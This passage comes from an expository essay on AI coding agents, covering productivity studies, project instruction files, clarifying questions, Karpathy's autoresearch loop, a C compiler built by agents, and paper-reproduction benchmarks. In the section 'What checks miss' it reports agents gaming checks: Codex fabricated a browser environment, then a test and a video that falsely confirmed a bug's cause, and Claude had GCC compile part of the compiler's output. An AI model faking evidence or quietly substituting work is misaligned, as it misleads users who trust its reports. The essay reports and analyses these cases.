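| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates changed direction, but both new intervals include zero. METR also considers the data unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

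Suppose the same developer also has a task that takes four hours with or without AI. If he submits only that task, AI appears to make no difference. With both tasks included, AI would cut the total from 24 hours to 6. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the speedup. It had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off other developers. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task took.

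The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) objected to claims that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but its data can't show how much faster. The new developers had a smaller measured speedup even though their repositories included smaller and less mature ones, where unwritten knowledge should matter less, but the intervals are so wide that this comparison means very little.

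### Written project instructions

Developers usually supply the knowledge an agent is missing in a file that it reads at the start of every session. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and Codex reads AGENTS.md. These files typically describe how the project is organized, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether the files help. They collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written such a file. Four agents attempted each task with the developers' file, with a model-written file, and with no file. Compared with no file, the success rate was 2.4% higher on average with the developers' files and 2% lower with the model-written ones, but either difference could be due to chance. Costs rose by up to 19% with the developers' files and by about 23% with the model-written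 ones.

The agents did act on the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and searched more of the code, which explains the higher cost. Many files included an overview of the repository, but agents with one were no quicker to reach the files they needed to change.

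*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found much the same with newer models. In 288 runs on tasks from three repositories, Claude Code's pass rate was 53.3% without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex's went from 58.8% to 56.9%. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment was too small to reliably detect even a 30-point effect. The clearest benefit was speed. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes, and with it Claude Code ran the suite less often and finished sooner.

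This may help explain why studies disagree about whether AGENTS.md files save time. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that linked the files to 28.6% shorter running times. A file can save time by steering the agent away from something slow, but it can waste time if it mainly prompts extra checks.

Khatri looked at the near misses, where the agent failed only a few tests, and concluded that agents lacked skill rather than knowledge. Some of his examples could support a different conclusion. In one, the author wanted the program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. Both are sensible designs, and the agent may have been able to write either one but not known which the author wanted. The project's file evidently didn't make this clear, since adding it never turned this failure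 into a pass for Codex, and Claude Code did no better with it.

These experiments were also poorly suited to measuring how much the files could help someone like Karpathy. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite each task into a precise description with a specification, which removed much of the ambiguity that a project file might have resolved. Both studies scored the results with tests, so agents got no credit for following the house style. The uv result suggests that a line such as "gradient averaging happens in the optimizer, so don't add DDP" would have had a good chance of working. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend using the files for specific instructions like this and leaving out what the repository already makes clear.

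### Whether agents ask

An agent that isn't sure what the author wants could ask. *ClarEval* (2026) tests this skill by rewriting clear tasks to be vague. For example, it changes "Sort the list of dictionaries by the 'id' key" to "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'", which could mean sorting the items or grouping them. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) similarly made tasks from SWE-bench Verified vague and found that models struggled to tell vague requests from complete ones. When models did interact with the user, they performed up to 74% better than without interaction.

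*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted the questions models asked before writing a program, with a limit of five. It used 419 programming tasks with missing details and 80 complete ones. Each incomplete task came with a list of the questions a programmer would need to ask. The table compares the researchers' own method with simply prompting the model to ask or write code.

| Model | Needed questions asked, simple prompt | Needed questions asked, CONTRA | Questions that were needed, simple prompt | Questions that were needed, CONTRA |
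|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 14.3% | 34.6% | 20.6% | 36.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.0% | 36.5% | 41.8% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.8% | 44.3% | 44.7% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.1% | 36.7% | 59.3% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.5's questions were usually worth asking, but it left out about 85% of the questions it needed to ask. The researchers ran all the models at low reasoning effort, so these figures may understate what the models can do. Claude Code and another agent, OpenHands, also scored below CONTRA, but the researchers ran both on a fairly small open model.

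CONTRA first has the model list many questions, each with two plausible answers. It drops questions that are irrelevant or that the task already answers. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, and all six run on the same inputs. CONTRA keeps the question only if the two groups reliably produce different outputs.

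This could have caught the MenuGen bug. One possible question is whether customers can pay with a different email address from the one they sign in with. If they can, the program has to credit a customer whose addresses differ. Otherwise it can match by email, which would leave that customer without credit. One test input with two addresses would distinguish the two versions, provided that the model came up with the question.

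CONTRA would be less useful for nanochat. It would discard the question of whether to merge six repeated lines into a shared function, because the answer doesn't affect the program's output. It would discard most questions about style and many about structure for the same reason. Karpathy would have wanted an agent to ask some of these questions, though he would have tired quickly of one that asked them all.

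### When the agent already has the instruction

Better instructions can give an agent facts it lacks, but they help less when the agent already has an instruction and acts against it, as often happens in real projects.

For 2,053 project instructions, Voria and colleagues used scripts to check whether the relevant changes that agents later made complied. Agents always followed 54.4% of these instructions and never followed 37.3%. The exact figures are uncertain because half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes, and a manual check found only 71.3% of the sampled scripts correct. But the split between always and never remained among instructions with at least five relevant changes.

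That looks worse than the results of Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that agents generally followed instructions. But their study mainly measured whether agents used a named tool, which is an easy instruction to follow. In the real projects, agents followed instructions about testing less often (49.2%) than those about implementation details (63.6%).

Some failures happen because the agent never read the rule. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), four agents worked in repositories with policies on AI-written contributions. They opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 ordinary runs. When the researchers quoted the rule on disclosing AI use, compliance rose from 37% to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 40% to 76% for GPT-5.5.

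Quoting a ban on AI contributions had almost no effect. Three of the agents never refused the work, and GPT-5.5 refused only 10% of the time. This is an extreme case, because obeying the ban meant abandoning the task the agent had just been given. Leaving out error handling takes much less restraint, and the OpenAI models in SlopCodeBench did write leaner code when told to. Still, agents seem better at adding a step than at holding back.

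Agents can also become less likely to follow instructions as a session goes on. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) varied the size and structure of the instruction file and the position of a simple rule within it. These changes had little effect, but compliance with the rule tended to fall as the agent wrote more code. One remedy is software that repeats the rule to the agent partway through the session.

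Agents can also give written instructions too much weight. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file and the existing code followed different conventions. For example, the file might call for `print` where every module used Python's logging tool. Without further guidance, 90.1% of the agents' choices matched the file and 4.2% matched the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote the existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those.

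Xu and Wu attribute this to the way models receive the two sources. The agent's software presents the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that a malicious web page can't take control of an agent. They then added a sentence to the user's instruction file telling the agent to follow the existing code when the documentation and code conflict. With that sentence, 91.4% of choices matched the code, and no agent rewrote existing modules.

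Following the file wasn't necessarily a misreading. A team might add a rule because it wants to move away from the old convention, in which case the code is out of date. The repository looks the same either way, and only the team knows whether it wants to keep the old convention. The added sentence worked because it told the agent what the team wanted, but it would give the wrong result for a team halfway through changing conventions.

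This suggests that Karpathy's custom code in nanochat was a weak way to tell an agent what he wanted, and that a written rule might have worked much better. But Xu and Wu tested only common conventions, so their experiment doesn't show that a written rule would override a habit as strong as wrapping a model in DDP. The autumn 2025 models may also have been worse at following such rules.

When an agent keeps breaking an important rule, the author can enforce it with a program. A short script could reject any change to nanochat that imports `DistributedDataParallel`, even if the agent had never read the rule or had forgotten it. A check for the MenuGen bug would be just as easy to write, but someone would first have to realize that a customer might have two email addresses.

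## Why tests and numerical targets change the result

In March 2026, five months after calling agents "net unhelpful" for nanochat, Karpathy let one work unsupervised on the project's training code for about two days, and the time needed to train the model fell by 11%. The models behind coding agents had improved by then, but the agent was also asked to lower a number that a script could calculate, rather than to write code Karpathy would be happy to keep, as he had wanted in October.

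### Karpathy's change of view

In the October interview with Patel, Karpathy called agents "cognitively lacking" and expected the problems to take about a decade to fix. In November he was still writing about 80% of his code by hand or with autocomplete and leaving 20% to agents. By December the proportions had reversed, according to a post of 26 January quoted in *LLM Coding Notes*. A month later he wrote that agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. He attributed the change to models that wrote better code and could stay coherent through long tasks. In March he told the podcast No Priors that he had probably not typed a line of code since December.

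According to The Decoder's summary of the January post, he said models still made subtle conceptual mistakes like "sloppy junior developers", acted on wrong assumptions without asking, and overcomplicated their solutions. These faults are close to the ones he had complained about with nanochat, but he thought agents had become worth using despite them. The 80% figure describes his programming as a whole, so it doesn't show how a December agent would have done on nanochat.

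### One file, one number, five minutes

Karpathy already had a routine for improving nanochat. The README of nanochat describes it: change something in the code, train a small 12-layer model for about five minutes, see if it helped, and repeat. In March 2026 he published a project that hands this routine to an agent. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, names three files that matter:

- `program.md` contains instructions in English, which the person writes and revises.
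- `train.py` contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. The agent may change anything in it.
- `prepare.py` loads the data and measures the result. The agent must leave it alone.

The training code is a cut-down nanochat for a single GPU, about 630 lines long according to the launch post quoted in Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*. The agent first runs it unchanged to get a baseline. After that it follows a simple loop:

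```text
best = score of the unchanged script
repeat until a person stops the agent:
    edit train.py and commit the change
    train for 5 minutes and measure the score
    if the score is better: keep the commit and update best
    otherwise: go back to the previous commit
```

If a run crashes, the agent can try a few fixes before giving up on the idea. It logs every attempt, including failures. The instructions forbid it from stopping to ask whether to continue, since the user may be asleep. At about 12 experiments an hour, it can run around 100 overnight.

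The score is validation bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text it was not trained on:

bits per byte = total prediction loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

*karpathy/autoresearch* scores models in bits per byte, where lower is better. It divides the total loss by bytes instead of tokens because models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose one model splits 1,000 bytes of text into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.2 nats, and another splits the same text into 200 longer tokens with an average loss of 2.7 nats. The second model has a higher loss per token, but its total loss is 540 nats against 550. That converts to 0.78 bits per byte against 0.79, so the second model is slightly better at predicting the text.

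The fixed time limit makes very different changes comparable. A bigger model may learn more from each step but complete fewer steps in five minutes, and the score reflects both effects. Fortune (2026) reported that the analyst Janakiram MSV named this arrangement "the Karpathy Loop" and defined it by its single editable file, single metric and time limit.

### What nanochat gained

nanochat keeps a public record of how long it takes, on a machine with eight GPUs, to train a model that beats OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of 22 evaluations. GPT-2 itself took 168 hours in 2019. The table combines nanochat's *Leaderboard* with a comment by Karpathy on Hacker News (2026).

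| Date in 2026 | Main change | Source of the change | Hours | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Starting point | Karpathy | 3.04 | |
| 2 February | Lower-precision arithmetic | Karpathy | 2.91 | 4% |
| 5 February | Larger batches | Karpathy | 2.76 | 5% |
| 3 March | Different training text | A contributor, ddudek, with Karpathy | 2.02 | 27% |
| 9 March | First round of autoresearch | Agent | 1.80 | 11% |
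| By 20 March | Second round of autoresearch | Agent | 1.65 | 8% |

Karpathy says that every improvement in the 9 March record came from a private version of autoresearch working on a 12-layer model. freeCodeCamp reports that it ran about 700 experiments over two days, about 20 of which produced useful changes. At the public version's rate of twelve experiments an hour, it would have run only 576 in that time, so the private version was probably faster or ran some experiments in parallel.

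Some of the finds were Karpathy's own oversights. He told No Priors that he had forgotten to apply weight decay, which keeps a model's weights from growing too large, to a group of weights called value embeddings. He had also not tuned the betas well enough in Adam, nanochat's other optimizer. The betas control how quickly the influence of old gradients fades. Karpathy had two decades of experience, considered the code fairly well tuned and had not expected the experiment to work.

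An agent that tries hundreds of changes and keeps the ones that score better will keep some by luck. If 3% of useless changes scored better by chance, 700 experiments would yield about 20 false improvements, as many as the agent reported. nanochat's results vary from run to run, and when Karpathy trained the 3 March model seven times with identical settings, three runs fell short of GPT-2's score. Bits per byte is a steadier measure, though, and he repeated the test on a larger model, where gains due to luck on the small one would be unlikely to carry over. With the agent's changes, five runs of a 24-layer model averaged 0.2690 on the evaluations, well above GPT-2's 0.2565, after training on about 8% less text per parameter.

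A common objection was that the agent had only tuned settings. One commenter on Hacker News argued that Bayesian optimization, a standard method that uses past trials to choose the next settings to try, would have found most of the changes much faster. Low also thought most of the changes were this kind of tuning. Karpathy replied that an agent can also rewrite the code, and the second round partly supports this. He told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, the code of the nanoGPT speedrun, and it implemented two changes to the model's architecture that helped. One, the smear gate, mixes some of the previous token's information into each token. The other, a backout connection, subtracts part of an earlier layer's output near the end. The agent had to write new PyTorch code for both, but the ideas were already in modded-nanogpt.

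The largest saving in the table came from new training text. The agent in the public version could not have made that change, because `prepare.py` handles the data and the agent can't edit that file. Karpathy had tried other datasets many times without success before ddudek found one that worked.

### Why a check helps with unfamiliar code

*Vibe Coding* (Tate, 2026) describes three things that can guide an agent: its priors, the evidence in the code, and correction, meaning anything that shows it made a mistake. In October, agents had strong priors that were wrong for nanochat, and they seemed to ignore or miss the evidence in the code. Correction came mostly from Karpathy, who had to read their output first.

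A verifier, meaning an automatic check such as a test suite or a measured loss, takes over much of that work. If about 20 of 700 changes were useful, the agent's success rate was roughly 1 in 35. A programmer who had to read 35 changes to find one worth keeping would reasonably call the agent net unhelpful. In autoresearch the script measured all of them, and the 34 failures cost only computing time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

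1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 in 35 chance of success, a single attempt has about a 3% chance, while 100 independent attempts overnight have about a 94% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since each builds on earlier changes and easy improvements run out. Still, the same agent could be a nuisance with one attempt and useful with 100, without being any better at writing code.

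A check can also correct a wrong assumption. Suppose an agent added DDP to nanochat on top of the custom routine, so that the GPUs averaged their gradients twice. Under a fixed time limit, the model would complete fewer training steps and probably score worse, so the loop would discard the change. The agent wouldn't need to have seen a similar codebase, or even to understand what went wrong.

In the earlier toy calculation, an agent that had read only the training script put the odds at 125 to 1 in favor of DDP. Suppose the author had written a test that fails whenever the program averages gradients twice, and that the test is 1,000 times more likely to fail if the project has its own routine. One failed test would bring the odds for DDP down to 1 to 8.

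But the error message has to identify the real mistake. In nanochat, an agent could clear the errors from an unwanted DDP wrapper by moving the wrapper a few lines down instead of removing it.

The approach also works on ordinary software. Willison describes how Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, used a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, the company's system for generating web pages from templates. The agent tried to make Liquid faster while a script ran the tests, and parsing and rendering became 53% faster. The agent needed the tests as well as the speed measurement because a program can become faster by skipping part of its work.

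### Where Karpathy expects ability to peak

Karpathy's broader explanation is that models are strongest on tasks where a computer can check the result and laboratories have trained for it. He had made part of this argument in his 2025 review. In April 2026 he gave a fuller version, which Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, summarizes with a contrast: models are extremely good at code and maths, but can give a foolish answer about whether to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. (The car has to get there too.)

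Even where tests can supply the reward, a laboratory still has to include that kind of task in training, and Karpathy said on the No Priors podcast in March that some of those choices are arbitrary. He offered jokes as a case where neither condition holds. When asked for a joke, he said, leading models still give the one about atoms making everything up, as they did three or four years earlier. In the same group he included models' trouble with understanding what he "had in mind" and with knowing when to ask questions.

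This explains why an agent could tune a training script well and still write code that Karpathy found bloated. But the claim is hard to test from outside, because whenever a model fails at a checkable task, someone can say that its developer hadn't trained it for that task. In a better test, a laboratory would announce a new kind of training task in advance, and outsiders would measure whether the model improved only on that kind of task.

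The claim is also about training, whereas the agent in autoresearch used its check while working. An agent can fix a program in an obscure language by running the program, even if its model was never trained on that language. But training on thousands of tested programs doesn't help an agent notice a mistake in a project that has no tests.

### A C compiler checked against GCC

A larger project shows how much work the checks themselves can take. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run, with the goal of compiling the Linux kernel. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. They wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust without internet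 access, using only Rust's standard library.

No agent was in charge. A script started a new session whenever one ended, and each session began with no memory of the last, so the agents kept notes in the repository. To claim a task, an agent created a text file with the task's name. If two agents chose the same task, the version-control system forced the second to choose another.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and other feedback. He wanted the checks to be nearly perfect, because otherwise "Claude will solve the wrong problem". He collected existing compiler test suites and wrote scripts that built open-source programs. He limited the test output to a few lines so that it wouldn't fill the agents' context, and he let them run a 1% or 10% sample, because left alone they would spend hours on the full set. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added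 a stricter system to keep such changes out.

At first there were hundreds of separate failing tests, so each agent could take a different one. But the kernel was a single huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC, a long-established free compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the files the agents' compiler had handled, and further builds could narrow it down. Halving the suspect files with each build finds one bad file among 1,000 in about ten builds. Some files worked separately but failed as a pair, and finding those pairs took extra searching.

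The finished compiler could build Linux 6.9 for three families of processor, as well as programs such as SQLite and FFmpeg. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites and could compile and run the game Doom. Its weaknesses were mostly in areas where the tests were less demanding or the constraints tighter:

- Its output ran more slowly than GCC's with all of GCC's optimizations turned off.
- Its assembler and linker, which do the last steps of producing a program, still had bugs, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.
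- On ordinary PC processors, one early stage of starting Linux has to fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' version came to over 60, so the compiler calls GCC for that stage.
- Carlini rated the Rust code as reasonable but nowhere near an expert's. He had assigned one agent to merge duplicated code and another to criticize the design.

By the end he was close to the limit of what the model could do. Fixing one thing often broke another, even with the tests in place.

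The agents wrote the codebase from scratch, but the problem was familiar. Programmers have written C compilers for decades, the language has a published standard, and GCC's source code is public. Opus 4.6 had no internet access, but it still had what it had learned in training. Chris Lattner, who created the C compiler Clang, reviewed the result and was generally impressed. Willison highlights Lattner's conclusion that AI is automating implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

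Carlini's project is good evidence that agents can build a large, unfamiliar codebase, but weak evidence that they can handle an unfamiliar idea. Its best check also depended on an existing solution, as did the tests for nanochat's Rust tokenizer, which compared it with a Python version. A measured loss, by contrast, can show that a method works better even if nobody has written that method before.

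### What checks miss

An agent can satisfy a check without doing what the check's author wanted. Carlini's compiler produced a working Linux kernel for PCs, but GCC compiled one stage of it. A test that only checked whether Linux started would have passed. Carlini knew about the substitution and wrote that Claude "simply cheats here", but a user who saw only the passing test would have thought the compiler was complete.

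Checks are even weaker when the agent writes them. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug in a user interface. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and reported that a test confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, which showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. But when Luu tried the program by hand, the bug didn't behave that way. Codex had built an artificial browser environment that produced the expected failure, so the test and the video were worthless as evidence. Its next answer was right, and Luu still thought it had saved a lot of time.

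autoresearch reduces this risk by putting the evaluation in a file the agent is told not to edit. That is only an instruction. Low points out that nothing in the code prevents an agent from changing the evaluation or removing the time limit, and suggests that with Claude the instruction was enough. Anyone who wanted more certainty could measure each saved change again with a clean copy of `prepare.py`.

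The score also omits things Karpathy cares about, such as unused options and confusing names, which have almost no effect on bits per byte. An adaptation of *autoresearch* for Apple computers addresses this by telling the agent that a gain of 0.001 is probably not worth adding 20 lines of "hacky" code, but is worth keeping if it comes from deleting code. In the simple reward model for padding, this would make λ, the penalty per line, about 0.00005 bits per byte. But the agent decides what counts as hacky, so the rule relies on the taste that Karpathy found agents lack.

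nanochat keeps a human check on top of the score. According to its leaderboard rules, a faster result may still be turned down if it bloats the code or seems too esoteric. It also has to work for models of other sizes, because nanochat is meant to produce a whole range of them. A change could win a five-minute test on a small model by helping it learn quickly at the start, and be useless or harmful in a longer run. Karpathy's trial on the 24-layer model tested for this, and an agent that saw only the five-minute score could not have.

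A programmer's intent is the hardest thing to write a check for. A programmer who had thought of testing MenuGen's payments with two email addresses would probably have mentioned the case to the agent. Karpathy accepts this limit for autoresearch. He told No Priors that if "you can't evaluate, then you can't auto-research it". He also said in that interview that pushing agents too far ahead makes the whole thing "net not useful", nearly the phrase he had used about nanochat.

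### Better models or a better task

Autoresearch is not proof that agents had overcome their trouble with nanochat, because too much changed between the two attempts.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Claude and Codex of autumn 2025 | Agents from after the December improvement |
| Code | Whole repository, about 8,000 lines | One training script, about 630 lines in the public version |
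| Request | Help write code worth keeping | Lower one number |
| Who judged the result | Karpathy, by reading it | A script |
| A failed attempt | Cost Karpathy time | Was undone automatically |

The public version of autoresearch also has no multi-GPU training, so it lacks the custom synchronization code that agents kept trying to replace. The private version may have kept that code. By March, Karpathy had finished designing nanochat and had made the decisions that agents had handled badly, so their job was to improve a working program.

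His own skill is another possible cause. He told No Priors that when an agent fails, it often feels like "a skill issue", meaning that the user gave poor instructions or arranged the work badly. With months of practice delegating most of his code, he would presumably have got more out of the October agents too.

Other projects show that the model and the setup can each make a large difference. Carlini gave his compiler project to successive Claude models. Earlier versions of Opus 4 could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce one that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't build any large real program. Opus 4.6 produced one that could build Linux. Carlini may have improved the tests along the way, but such a large improvement on the same task suggests that better models mattered a great deal. The effect of the setup is clearer in the esoteric-language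 problems, where GPT-5.4 went from solving almost none to almost all of them once it could run its code freely.

Two experiments with nanochat could help separate the effect of the setup from the effect of newer models. In the first, someone could run autoresearch with an agent from October 2025. If that agent also found useful changes, the setup would deserve much of the credit. In the second, an agent from March 2026 could help write the original repository, with Karpathy reading the result. If it still wrapped the model in DDP and filled the code with error handlers, his October complaint would still apply despite the improvement in models. The second experiment would be difficult to run fairly now, because nanochat has been public since October 2025 and newer models may have trained on it.

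## Turning a described research idea into working code

Much research engineering consists of getting a published idea to run in a particular codebase. Patel asked Karpathy why a model told to "Add RoPE embeddings" would do it the wrong way, and Karpathy replied that models "know, but they don't fully know". RoPE (rotary position embeddings) gives a language model information about where each token is in the text.

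Patel gave rotary embeddings as an example, and Karpathy never said that an agent had got them wrong. But they illustrate Karpathy's point well, because the method takes only a few lines and most of the possible mistakes are in the code around it.

### Adding rotary embeddings to a model

In attention, each token has a query and a key, which are lists of numbers. The model multiplies one token's query by another's key, number by number, and adds up the results. This total, the dot product, determines how much the first token draws on the second, but it doesn't depend on where the two tokens are. GPT-2 solves this by adding a learned vector for each position before the first layer. Rotary embeddings instead group the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle that grows with position. For a query pair (q₁, q₂) at position m:

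q₁′ = q₁ cos(mθ) + q₂ sin(mθ)

q₂′ = q₂ cos(mθ) − q₁ sin(mθ)

A key at position n rotates by nθ in the same way. The dot product of two pairs depends only on their lengths and the angle between them, so position affects the result only through the difference, (m − n)θ. A programmer can test the function by checking that two tokens give the same dot product at positions 5 and 3 as at 105 and 103.

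An agent's function could pass this test and still break the model. Attention runs in several parallel "heads". Suppose the codebase stores queries in the order batch, head, position, but the agent's function expects batch, position, head. If the function reads the number of positions from the data, it will count heads instead and rotate every token in a head by the same angle. The rotations then cancel out in the dot product. The script runs and the training error falls, but the rotation gives the model no information about position.

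Another assumption comes from text generation, where a chatbot usually saves time by keeping the keys of earlier tokens and processing only the newest token. Code that numbers positions from zero on each call would then treat every new token as the first. Training would go normally, but the chatbot would write badly.

The new method also has to fit the model's scaling and training settings. The first task in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) is a real example. The old script divides each attention output by √24. The new script adds rotary embeddings and multiplies the output by 1/√(2 × number of layers), which is equivalent for a 12-layer model. An agent that added the new line without deleting the old one would divide the output by 24 instead of about 4.9. The new script also doubles the amount of text per training step and changes the learning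 rate, which controls the size of each weight update.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

That task comes from the nanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a small GPT-2 model, which originally had 124 million parameters, until its loss is 3.28 or lower on text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. A loss of 3.28 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27. On the wall-clock track, the record goes to the script that reaches this loss in the least real time on one machine with eight H100 GPUs.

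The time fell from 45 minutes in mid-2024 to under 3 minutes by May 2025. In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported a cut from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds through what he called "AI-for-AI work".

Since only elapsed time counts, contestants can help the model learn from less text or make the GPUs do the same work faster. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists ten machine learning changes from 2025 that saved roughly 19 seconds and six engineering changes that saved about 9. A change that helps the model learn can still take too long to compute. The Muon optimizer brought a large gain, and a later record saved another two minutes by dividing Muon's extra work among the GPUs.

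### Reproducing known records

Zhao and colleagues turned 19 of the speedrun's improvements into tasks. The agent receives the script behind one record and tries to match the next record's time. Its score is the share of the human speedup that it recovers:

share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − next record's time)

The rotary embeddings record cut the time from 45 minutes to 31.4. An agent that got it down to 38.2 minutes would score 50%.

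The agents worked either without hints or with one or more of three descriptions of the human changes: pseudocode, a text explanation, and a mini-paper. DeepSeek-R1 drafted these, and the researchers checked and corrected them. Four models each had 20 attempts per run, under five search procedures. The simplest procedure produced 20 separate versions of the script, while others kept improving the fastest version or debugging broken ones. With three repeats, this came to 6,840 runs.

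Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. The table shows the results with hints under Multi-AIDE, a procedure that both improves and debugs earlier versions.

| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 43% | 16% | 23% | 18% |
| Text | 17% | 7% | 16% | 14% |
| Mini-paper | 25% | 20% | 16% | 19% |
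| All three | 46% | 41% | 26% | 20% |

These results are for models from early 2025. Even with all three descriptions, the best agent recovered less than half of a speedup that people had already achieved.

Many attempts crashed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the most broken scripts, and their share grew as the search went on. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it tried the complicated changes in the hint and introduced bugs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scripts crashed less often but gained less speed, which suggests it wrote safer code without properly implementing the faster method.

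On the rotary embeddings task, o3-mini surprisingly did best without hints, recovering between 99% and 102% of the speedup, depending on the search procedure. With pseudocode it recovered 52% to 71%, and with the mini-paper only 20% to 34%. The score measures time, so it doesn't show whether the agent used rotary embeddings. The human record also changed the learning rate, and o3-mini may have matched its time with easier changes like that one. With hints, it was asked to make a specific set of changes, which were evidently harder to get working.

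The hints for this task also had faults. The pseudocode gave only the first of the two rotation formulas, so the agent had to supply the other from memory. The text hint described an increase in the learning rate from 0.0015 to 0.0018 as threefold. An agent that followed the hints literally would have gone wrong, though one that knew the method well could have noticed both problems.

Documentation didn't help with an unfamiliar library. One record uses FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool released in August 2024, possibly after training for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had ended. When the researchers added a guide with examples, o3-mini's score on that task fell from 10% to 6% and DeepSeek-R1's from 9% to 7%. Documentation did help with updated functions in the study by Ashik and colleagues, but those programs were short, while the FlexAttention task required the agent to rework the attention code inside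 a full training script.

The researchers also had o3-mini build on its own output instead of starting each task from the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second and none of the third. It had recovered about 60% of the second speedup when it started from the human version of the script. Its own changes had evidently made the script harder to improve, though the researchers tested only three steps.

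None of this measures whether Karpathy would have kept the code. The prompt told agents that the user did "not care how organized or disorganized the code is".

### Rebuilding a paper from scratch

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 20 machine learning papers from a 2024 conference. The agents had to write all the code themselves, rather than fit it into an existing repository, and reproduce the results without looking at the original code. Each paper's authors helped write a list of requirements and clarified points that the paper left vague. The lists contain 8,316 requirements in total, such as that the code implements a certain method, that an experiment has run, or that its result matches the paper. A language model graded each requirement as passed or failed, and the score is a weighted average of those grades.

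Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the main test, with 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, partly because it often stopped early. When the researchers removed the option to stop and told the agents to work in small steps, o1 rose to 24.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 16.1%. On three of the papers, machine learning PhDs and PhD students scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts at each paper, while o1 scored 26.6%. o1 was ahead at first but made little progress after the first hour.

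A cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades only whether the code looks right and never runs it. On this version, o1 scored 43.4%. A year later, *EvoMaster* (2026) reported 74.40% for its own agent, which follows a procedure designed for papers and revises its code with guidance from a judge. Codex, a general-purpose agent, scored 49.07% in the same comparison, so much of the gain may come from the procedure. Code-Dev is also a poor guide to whether code works, since o1's scores on it correlated only weakly with its scores on the full test.

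The most recent replication results are lower. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference, and one result from each that the agent had to reproduce within a set tolerance. They grouped the papers by what their authors had released.

| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
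| Code, data and trained model | Run or evaluate it | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model first | 27% |
| No code | Write the method from the paper | 15% |

Missing code may not explain the whole drop from 41% to 15%, because the groups contain different papers. Each agent also tried each paper only once. The researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the best agents of 2026 may do considerably better. People often fail to reproduce papers too. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort in which a researcher reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without the original code, but with no comparable limit on time or computing.

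### Rebuilding a method inside its repository

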